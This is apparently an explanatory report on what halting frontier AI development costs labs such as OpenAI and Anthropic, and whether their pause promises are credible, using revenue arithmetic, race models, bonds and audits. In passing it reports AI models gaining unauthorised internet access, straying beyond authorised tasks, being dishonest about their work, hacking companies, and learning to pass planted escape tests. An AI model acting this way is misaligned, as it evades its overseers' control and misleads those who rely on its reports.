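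Adler's complaint about missing preventative controls was also justified, because the monitoring caught the September incident only after a model had gained unauthorised access to the internet. GPT-6 Astra had passed OpenAI's decoy tests, but GPT-6.1 then did worse at staying within its authorised tasks. Barez had warned that training a model to pass the tests that exposed a fault does not necessarily remove the cause.

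Outside investigators may eventually give a fuller account of what went wrong at Anthropic. Anthropic says its agreement with METR lasts at least eight weeks, covers records from beyond the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

An investigation of that kind can establish what the models did and whether the company described it honestly. Motive is harder to establish, because in August safety, staff morale, political pressure and reputation all gave both labs reasons to slow down. Telling these motives apart would require a case where they conflict, such as a halt that angers employees or helps a competitor win a major customer. Neither lab is known to have faced that choice in 2026.

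## What does a halt cost the lab that makes it?

A halt delays the revenue from a new model, and some customers may leave for a competitor and never return. The lab may also pay for computers it cannot fully use, fall behind in its research and find it harder to raise money. But it may avoid an accident, keep staff who would have resigned, and earn the trust of business customers and governments. For a lab as large as OpenAI, a delay of a few weeks costs fairly little unless it drives customers away for good.

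### Delayed sales and lost customers

Suppose a lab has annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) of $50 billion, and a new model would raise it by 10%, or $5 billion a year. Each month of delay then costs the lab about $420 million in revenue. This assumes the extra revenue starts on the day of release and the next model still arrives on its original date, so the delay shortens this one's time on sale.

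The table also includes customers who leave during a one-month delay. It assumes they leave immediately, never return, and would otherwise have kept spending the same amount.

| Existing revenue lost for good | Total cost after one year | Total cost after three years | Time until lost customers cost as much as the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.42 billion | $0.42 billion | Never |
| 1% | $0.92 billion | $1.92 billion | 10 months |
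| 2% | $1.42 billion | $3.42 billion | 5 months |
| 5% | $2.92 billion | $7.92 billion | 2 months |

If customers who account for 5% of revenue leave, losing them makes up about 95% of the three-year cost. These figures measure lost revenue, which overstates lost profit because the lab no longer pays to serve those customers.

Nobody has published how many customers a halt drives away. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, has a half-life of six to 12 months, but that the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had 54% of the business market for AI coding and was built into the systems that customers use to test and release software. A short halt probably loses few customers like these, but any who leave will be hard to win back.

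Other customers can leave gradually because they pay by usage. They can send part of their work to a competitor without cancelling anything, and bring it back just as easily. These customers provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*.

A lab that restricts a model can lose customers even if it releases the model on time. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's hacking abilities would also keep some agencies and businesses from using it to repair their own systems, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

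A halt costs a lab more when the lab is growing quickly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, or about 13% a month. If a halt delayed all of that growth by one month, revenue in every later month would be about 12% lower than without the halt, for as long as the growth lasted. This is close to a worst case, because much of a lab's growth comes from models it is already selling.

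### Computing power and research

On 18 August OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research," but it gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure equals only about five hours of OpenAI's revenue at its second-quarter rate. The estimate leaves out engineers' time and delayed research, which probably cost much more.

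OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, and reinforcement learning requires a lot of it. If, hypothetically, monitored inference took up 30% of a lab's computing power, monitoring would add 6% to the total.

OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring expense continues after training resumes, so a two-week pause can raise costs permanently. False alarms add to the expense because staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

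Idle computers could cost the lab more than delayed sales. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Assuming the company pays this evenly over ten years, it would owe about $6.7 billion a month, and leaving a tenth of the computers idle for a month would waste about $670 million. The real payments probably start lower and grow as new data centres open.

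A lab that is short of computing power can avoid much of this waste by using its training computers to serve customers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst describes computing power as a possible bottleneck for Anthropic, which cannot sell services it lacks the computers to run. A training pause might even raise sales for a while, and the main drawback would be slower research.

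A halt sets a lab back more if the lab also stops using its newest model internally. Anthropic told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A lab that withholds a model only from customers can still use it for this work. OpenAI gave up more in September, when it stopped its own staff from using its latest models with tools. If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, a month lost early could delay later models by more than a month.

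### Raising money

OpenAI depends on outside investors more than Anthropic does. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that rate the money would last nearly three years, so OpenAI could survive a halt of a month or two. The greater danger is that a halt weakens sales just before the company needs new investors. OpenAI is already struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, and Forlini suggests that slow revenue growth is one reason.

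Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Kedrosky reports that it earned $1.1 billion in interest over six months, more than its operating loss in the same period. That interest, about $0.18 billion a month, would cover more than two-fifths of the monthly cost of delay in the worked example.

Withholding Mythos did not stop Anthropic from raising money. In April, when the company was valued at around $380 billion, Nolan (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that the decision could benefit it in the long run. A funding round in late May valued Anthropic at about $965 billion, according to the news aggregator Particle News, though investors were probably responding mainly to its rapid sales growth.

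### What a halt can save

A halt would save a lab the most if it prevented an accident. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. A lab would have to pay the uninsured part, up to the point of bankruptcy, and victims would bear the rest.

If an accident would cost the lab $50 billion (an assumed figure), a delay costing $0.42 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 0.8 percentage points. If the delay also drives away 2% of revenue for three years, it must lower the chance by about 6.8 points to be worthwhile. Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, so two honest managers could disagree about whether the same halt makes financial sense.

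A voluntary halt may also prevent a government from imposing a worse one. After the Commerce Department's order in June forced Anthropic to switch off two models, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. Foreign customers might also move to suppliers in their own countries. A lab that delays a release can at least choose the date and warn its customers.

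But restraint does not always win a government's trust, and officials may punish it when it gets in their way. After Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The dispute was over restrictions on how a customer could use Anthropic's models, rather than a decision to halt one.

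A halt could also help a lab keep its staff. More than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, according to SmarterX, so a lab that refuses to slow down risks offending many people it would struggle to replace. But a reputation for caution does not guarantee that they stay. The State of AI describes a researcher, Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and later resigned. He considered its safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead.

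### Did cancelling GPT-6.1 stall OpenAI's revenue?

OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and around 20% below its internal target. The stall began almost exactly when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Forlini, at least part of the stall was due to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November instead.

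The target implied by these figures is about $62.5 billion, so OpenAI was $12.5 billion short. To close that gap, GPT-6.1 would have had to raise revenue by 25% within two months of its launch. A 10% increase would have closed two-fifths of it. It is unclear whether the target was based on GPT-6.1 being released.

Competition explains some of the shortfall, though probably less than the list of new rival models suggests. One early tester preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to GPT-6.2 for programming. But Google's Neon, which Forlini also mentions, did not come out until late November, and Amazon's Ergo came out in December, too late to affect these figures.

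Falling prices could also hide growth in use. If a lab's prices fall by 20% and customers use its models 25% more, its revenue stays the same. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that insiders said customers had not increased their spending. Either lower prices or a loss of interest could explain this.

The revenue figure is partly a forecast. Landymore writes that OpenAI adds subscription income to a yearly projection based on recent usage, while Forlini reports that the company declined to explain its method. A few slow weeks could therefore change the annual figure considerably.

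OpenAI's revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters, although it paused training twice and slowed Astra in the third. This suggests that the halts did little immediate harm to sales, which still came from models already available. They could have hurt later sales, since a training pause in July may affect a model released in November.

The reception of GPT-6.2 also suggests that a new model does not always bring in more money. Customers might have disliked GPT-6.1 as well, especially once they noticed that it was not always honest about its work. OpenAI might then have lost more customers by releasing it than it did by cancelling it. Records of which customers left in October, and what they bought instead, would be much more informative than total revenue.

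### Anthropic's sales while it withheld Mythos

Anthropic's revenue grew quickly while it kept its strongest model off general sale. Particle News reports that its annualised revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by about the start of June. Articles quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026) put its revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and roughly $17 billion for the third quarter. Wheatley gives $11.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter.

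| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Availability of Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | About $4.7 billion | – | Not yet announced |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | About 147% | Selected partners, then a safer version in June |
| July to September | About $17 billion | About 45% | Safer version on general sale |

Wheatley puts second-quarter growth at more than 50%, which greatly understates it if the half-year total is right. Growth was much faster while Anthropic withheld Mythos than after it released a version to everyone.

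Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring does not show that withholding Mythos helped, because the company was selling other models and Claude Code was already popular with businesses. Revenue might have grown even faster if everyone had been able to buy Mythos. Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter to users' dislike of several Opus models, problems with how Fable retained data, and strong competition from GPT-6 Astra.

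However, demand was already straining Anthropic's supply of computers, which fits Pouladian's claim that the company could not have run Mythos for everyone. If so, the restriction cost Anthropic only the difference between what Mythos and the existing models could earn on the same chips. The example shows that a lab can withhold its best model for two months and still prosper, at least if its other products are selling well.

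### How long before a lab loses its lead?

A lab that stops completely loses a three-month lead in three months, if its closest competitor continues at the speed both had before. If the pause stops only half of its progress, the lead lasts six months:

time until the lead is gone = length of the lead ÷ share of progress stopped

In early June Anthropic expected competitors to have models of Mythos's class within six to 12 months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Three months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was also unusually good at hacking. A lab that planned a pause around that forecast could have lost its lead months earlier than it expected.

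If each lab had a three-month lead, OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning would use up at most a sixth of it, and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would use up as much as half if the company could not make up the time. The loss is smaller under PitchBook's half-life, which assumes that a lead halves every six to 12 months while a lab stands still. Six weeks would then reduce the lead by between 8% and 16%.

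OpenAI and Anthropic are often less than three months apart, and each has led at different times. Even a short pause could put either one behind, but its next release could put it back in front. By September, at least one analyst considered OpenAI's model the best available, despite the company's halts in July and August.

A lab's lead over open-weight models may last longer. SmarterX expected them to catch up in six to 12 months, though that forecast could prove too long, as Anthropic's did. PitchBook adds that open-weight models narrow the gap in test scores but don't offer the support and integration that large customers pay for, so a lab can lose its technical lead before it loses those customers.

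### A model of the race to release

Each lab's fear of losing customers to the other can push both to release too early. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, analyses this as a preemption game, in which each player wants to move just before its rival. Two firms start developing a model at the same time. The longer a firm waits, the better its model becomes, though improvement slows down. The first to release permanently gets a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets the rest. Each firm tries to maximise:

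value = e<sup>−rt</sup> × quality at release × market share

Here t is the release date, and r measures how much less the firm values money that arrives later. In Qi's example, quality is 1 − e<sup>−t</sup>, so it approaches a maximum of 1, and r is 0.1. A firm with no rival would release at t = 2.40, when its model reaches 91% of maximum quality.

If a firm expects its rival to release at 2.40, it does better by releasing slightly earlier and taking the larger share. The rival reasons the same way, so the date moves earlier until releasing a poor model first is worth no more than releasing a good one second. Qi calculates this date for α = 0.7, and the same equation gives the other dates below.

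| Share of the first to release | Earliest release date | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 91% |
| 55% | 1.05 | 65% |
| 70% | 0.38 | 32% |
| 90% | 0.08 | 8% |

In this model, the cost of a halt depends on when it happens. Suppose the leader's share is 70%. At t = 1, a firm that releases first earns 0.40. If it halts and its rival releases instead, it earns only 0.21 by releasing second at t = 2.40, a loss of 46%. At t = 0.38, releasing first and releasing second are both worth 0.21, so letting the rival go first costs the firm nothing.

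If both firms released at 0.38, as Qi concludes, each would get half the market and earn only 0.15, so either would do better to wait. The payoffs imply that one firm releases early and the other much later. Widely spaced releases would fit these payoffs better than the cluster of releases by four labs in November 2025, which Qi cites as support for the model.

The assumption that releasing first gives a permanent advantage also looks too strong. In the model, a firm loses the same market share whether it releases a day or a year after its rival. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT before Anthropic launched Claude, and by the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was 73% higher than OpenAI's. Labs release new models every few months, so customers have repeated chances to switch.

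Qi also assumes that a better model is always safer and that firms ignore the harm they cause. But GPT-6.1 was more capable and less honest than its predecessors, and a lab that expects lawsuits or a government order has its own reasons to wait. Qi's model is most useful for showing why a lab that believes customers never switch would fear even a short delay, but it probably exaggerates the cost of the 2026 halts.

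### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation that will not always put investors' profits first. Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with those of the people it affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives its managers some legal room to accept the cost of a halt, though it doesn't oblige them to halt a model.

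The prospectus is more credible than a blog post because, as The State of AI points out, a company can be held liable for what it tells potential investors. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing. But liability also gives lawyers a reason to include every conceivable danger, so the length of the warnings is poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks those dangers are.

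Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, it would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow its development only if the rest of the industry did too. Its core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. A company that believes this has to treat a long research delay as a threat to its survival, which is far more serious than losing a few months of sales.

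Five weeks after filing the prospectus, Anthropic postponed training its next model without waiting for anyone else. It may have expected a six-week delay to cost little, or it may have become more willing to slow down alone than Mowshowitz had concluded.

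## Can a lab credibly promise to pause on its own?

Anthropic postponed its next model in November 2026, showing that a lab can stop without waiting for its rivals. A promise to stop later is harder to believe. Outsiders can ask what a lab gave up by actually pausing, but a lab that only promises to pause has given up nothing yet and can still change its mind.

It may well have reason to. A promise brings most of its rewards early, by impressing regulators and attracting staff who worry about safety. The cost comes only when a test finds a danger and the lab has to give up sales. In the model of a costly halt, a lab with a dangerous model stops if the loss it expects from releasing the model (L) plus the reward for seeming careful (B) exceeds the profit it gives up (P). A promise adds F, the penalty for breaking it, so the lab stops if:

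L + B + F > P

Suppose L is 3, B is 2 and F is 4, for a total of 9. If P is 6 when the lab promises to pause, the lab can sincerely intend to keep its promise. If P has risen to 15 by the time a test finds a danger, the lab does better by continuing. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a plan that was best when someone made it is no longer best when they have to carry it out.

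Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between February and June 2026, so what a lab would give up by pausing can change within months. A larger lab also has more to lose from an accident, but that potential loss may not grow as fast as what it would give up by pausing. The damage to its reputation from abandoning the promise may also be small, because a lab can rewrite the promise before the danger appears, which is less embarrassing than breaking it afterwards.

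### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, contained the best-known promise by a lab to pause on its own. Axios describes it as a commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic dropped the commitment in the February 2026 version, arguing that a lone pause "could result in a world that is less safe."

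The argument against pausing alone is that a lab that stops loses its lead, customers and influence to developers who take fewer precautions. Anthropic repeated part of this argument in June. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company said a pause by one lab would achieve much less than a joint one. Amodei adds that a leading lab has more power to draw others towards good practice, although he thinks a lab in second place still has some.

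Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe depends on how dangerous the pausing lab's own model is. Suppose a rival's model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and Anthropic's has a separate 10% chance. If both labs continue, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If Anthropic stops, it is 10%, so the pause backfires only if it nearly doubles the rival's risk. If Anthropic's model carried a risk of only 1%, the combined risk would be 10.9%, and the pause would backfire if it raised the rival's risk by just one percentage point. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest when its own model is fairly safe. But the old promise applied only when the company could not control its model, which is when stopping would do the most good.

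Critics also object that every lab can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic induces its competitors to race by racing to stay ahead of them. If so, the careless rivals Anthropic worries about are moving fast partly in response to its own speed.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the company's February decision to drop its unilateral commitment. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories want faster AI development, so the number of signatures does not measure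 support for the old promise.

Twelve days after the statement appeared, Anthropic postponed its next model anyway. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial." The company paused alone nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so, which made the policy change a poor guide to its behavior. The postponement doesn't restore the promise, though, because Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long, and it has not shown that it would stop when a test required it to.

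Amodei's November essay also contains a new promise. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." The promise depends on what the company believes, so outsiders could hardly ever show that Anthropic had broken it.

The company's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones is easier to check, at least for insiders. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore 16% to 23% as long as the one it would accept if its American competitors had to wait too. Part of the gap may reflect caution about an untested rule, but it gives a rough idea of how much competition limits what a lab will promise.

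### OpenAI's rule and its exceptions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a rule like Anthropic's old promise. If a model reaches the Critical level in hacking, biological and chemical weapons, or self-improvement, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI must also keep the risk sufficiently low while development continues.

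OpenAI's framework describes in some detail when to stop but includes little about when to start again. Its lists of possible safeguards and ways to test them are for the High level, one step below Critical. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. A safety advisory group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. The board's power to reverse a decision is the only check in the document that doesn't depend on the chief executive.

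OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer, sharing information to prove this. These conditions stop OpenAI from quietly matching the least careful lab, but a competitor's behaviour can still weaken the promise. Standards could fall across the industry if labs lower their safeguards in turn, each staying only slightly safer than the last.

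In its framework, OpenAI predicted that it would update the document before any model reached the Critical level. It began rewriting the framework in August 2026, while parts of Astra's development were paused, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical. Some revision was sensible, since the 2025 text left the Critical standard blank. But a company writing a standard that its own valuable model must meet has an obvious reason to make the standard achievable. The old rule still seems to have had some effect, because OpenAI slowed Astra's development when it merely could not rule out that the model was Critical.

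An older OpenAI promise is even more open to interpretation. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI decides which projects fit that description, so competitors can't base their plans on the promise.

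### The same two labs in two different games

Whether one lab's pause can accomplish anything depends on how its rival would most like to respond. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, even though both would do better if they both cooperated. In this invented example, Lab 1's payoff comes first in each pair.

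| Prisoner's dilemma | Lab 2 stops | Lab 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 stops | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| Lab 1 continues | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Lab 2 stops, Lab 1 gets 8 by continuing and 6 by stopping. If Lab 2 continues, Lab 1 gets 2 by continuing and nothing by stopping. Continuing is better for Lab 1 in both cases, and the same is true for Lab 2, so both continue and get 2 each, although each would get 6 if both stopped.

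Now suppose both labs come to fear an accident so much that racing ahead alone is worth 4 instead of 8, and nothing else changes.

| Assurance game | Lab 2 stops | Lab 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 stops | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Lab 1 continues | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each lab now prefers to stop if the other does, since 6 is more than 4, but still prefers to continue if the other continues. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each player mainly needs assurance that the other will stop. If p is the probability that Lab 2 stops, Lab 1 should stop when 6p > 4p + 2(1 − p), that is, when p is above 50%. Two labs that both want to stop can therefore keep racing if each thinks the other is less than 50% likely to stop.

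In the prisoner's dilemma, if one lab pauses alone, its rival gets 8 and it gets 0. The pause may still prevent an accident with that lab's own model, but it gives the rival no reason to stop. In the assurance game, a lab that visibly stops first can lead the other to stop too. Once Lab 2 sees that Lab 1 has stopped, it gets 6 if it also stops and 4 if it continues, so it stops. Lab 1 can foresee this, so it can safely stop first.

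Lab 2 will stop only if it believes Lab 1's pause is real and will last. If it thinks there is a 40% chance of that, stopping is worth 2.4 on average and continuing is worth 2.8, so it continues. An announcement without evidence can therefore fail even when both labs want to stop. Coordination is harder with more competitors. If a lab needs all four of its rivals to stop, and each is independently 80% likely to, the chance that all four do is 41%.

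Labs can have reason to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they face it repeatedly. Suppose they make the same choice with every new generation of models, and each stops as long as the other does but never stops again once the other has continued. A lab that continues alone gains 2 once and loses 4 in every later round. Cooperating is then in a lab's interest if it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But a lab that expects AI to start improving itself may think that the winner of this round will win for good, so the threat of future retaliation would do little to deter it.

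### Which game are the labs playing?

Public calls for a joint slowdown do not show which game the labs are in, because in both tables two labs get more from stopping together than from racing. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would sincerely ask for a joint pause and then cheat on it. The games differ only in what a lab would do if its rivals had already stopped.

There is little evidence on whether a lab can credibly promise to pause on its own. In August 2026 Anthropic paused some of its training while OpenAI was slowing down, but Anthropic was dealing with its own break-ins and might have paused anyway. On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its postponement, OpenAI proposed common limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, mentions no matching delay by OpenAI. If the announcement had assured OpenAI of Anthropic's restraint, OpenAI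 might have offered one, although it would have had only a few hours to decide.

A lab's lobbying may be better evidence of its intentions than its essays. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York state legislator Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A lab in an assurance game should welcome audits that also cover its rivals, because they would give it the assurance it needs. OpenAI may have objected only to the details of those bills, but opposition to audits in general would suggest that it wants to keep the option of continuing.

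The labs may also have different payoffs. Senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic say they fear losing control of the technology, which would lower the value they put on racing alone. A competitor that thinks the danger is exaggerated would still value racing alone at 8, as in the first table. One such lab is enough to put the others at a serious disadvantage if they hold back.

### Can outside reviewers verify a pause?

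In the assurance game, two labs may need only a reviewer who can confirm a pause. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the summer's incidents after they happened. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed more continuous review in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with evaluators working inside each lab and having access like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors and has since begun working with such evaluators.

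Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power among different uses. The division of computing power matters most for a training pause. If a lab says it has stopped training but the share of its chips devoted to training hasn't fallen, an evaluator can ask why.

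An outside evaluator may not be able to publish the evidence behind its findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its right to redact the text to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had taken place, so readers' trust in the findings depends largely on their trust in METR. That might not be enough for a competitor deciding whether to stop. Any inspection of a pause would have difficulty avoiding the same secrecy, because the records that prove the pause also show how the lab trains its models.

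Evaluators also cannot order a lab to stop, but they raise F, the penalty for breaking a promise, because someone credible would notice the breach. If P has grown large enough, the lab may still break its promise and accept the embarrassment.

### Restart conditions that outsiders can test

Evaluators can judge a pause only against a stated condition for ending it. The conditions that OpenAI set in September and Amodei set in November depend on the companies' own confidence and satisfaction, so evaluators cannot test whether they have been met.

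Medical researchers can commit to a stopping rule before a trial has results, and a lab could do the same for restarting. It might promise not to resume training until its monitoring catches at least 95% of attempts to escape a test environment. An outside tester could then plant attempts without warning the staff. If the monitoring catches 59 out of 59, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, since a weaker system would pass less than one time in twenty. As in a drug trial, the lab would also have to fix in advance how many times it can try to pass.

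Fixed conditions have two drawbacks. A model may learn to behave well on the kind of attempt the tester plants, and the staff may discover a danger that the test doesn't cover. A lab can deal with the second problem by treating the published condition as a minimum that it may add to but not relax.

### Bonds, fines and state laws

A lab could make its promise expensive to break by depositing money with a third party and agreeing to forfeit it if the lab trained or released a model it had promised to hold back. No frontier lab is known to have done this.

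In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lab gains 2 by continuing, whatever its rival does. If both labs post bonds of 3, each does better to stop, and the dilemma disappears. If only one lab posts a bond, its promise to stop is credible, but its rival can exploit this by continuing, which leaves the first lab with nothing and the rival with 8.

A conditional bond avoids this problem. Suppose a lab loses its bond of 3 only if it continues after its rival has stopped. Continuing alone is then worth 5, less than the 6 from stopping together, but the lab can still protect itself by continuing if its rival does. The bond turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, though a demanding one, since each lab should stop only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to stop. The bond also depends on someone being able to verify whether the rival has really stopped.

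State laws work similarly, with fines instead of deposits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will also require annual independent audits starting in 2028. The lead sponsors of three state laws call recent reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

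These fines are tiny compared with the cost of a pause. In the earlier example, a pause costs $420 million a month, so a $1 million fine equals less than two hours of delay. A court ruling that a lab broke its own safety rules would probably hurt more than the fine, because customers, insurers and injured people could all use it against the company.

A more basic weakness is that the lab writes its own framework. California's law lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so a lab can legally drop a promise before it falls due, as Anthropic did. Legal force may also discourage clear promises, because a company that can be punished for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment the month after the law took effect, though it gave a different reason and the timing could be a coincidence.

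Audits help most when a promise is specific. An auditor can verify whether a lab ran the tests it promised to run, but not whether its chief executive was "confident."

Federal law could strengthen or override these state rules. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and Mowshowitz quotes him and agrees. Amodei also wants companies that comply with the federal law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. If courts did treat a lab's published framework as evidence of what reasonable care requires, breaking it would become more expensive even without a new fine.

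### "Pacing the Frontier" and the plans that followed

Most of the labs' recent proposals ask for a joint pause, which avoids the problem of one lab pausing alone. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, employees of several labs published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) stresses that the signatories wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

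Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed the letter, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, was conspicuously missing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity, said the letter was "softpedaling" the danger.

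OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, but the endorsements were not binding and required no sacrifice. The letter could still matter in an assurance game, because each lab learned from it that many senior people at the other wanted the option to slow down. Employees who signed such a letter are also more likely to object or resign if their own company later breaks a promise to pause.

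Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that in November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of the pace of AI development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next an average probability of one in eight (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so labs would agree not to go below a set level until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

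On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built a broader proposal on this idea. They wrote that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a lab should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future. They also said OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost," and argued that shared rules would keep careful labs from falling behind. The proposal isn't yet a specific commitment because, as Constantin points out, it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

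Anthropic's chief scientist replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss figures, which labs rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, a lab can easily game it, and limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which improves a model's abilities without affecting the loss measured before that stage.

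The events of 2026 support his objection. OpenAI's summer pause applied to reinforcement learning, the training stage that both labs identified as a source of their agents' misconduct. A limit based on loss would have allowed that training to continue. A lab close to the limit would also be tempted to make its model look worse than it is, for instance by leaving out training data that resembles the test text.

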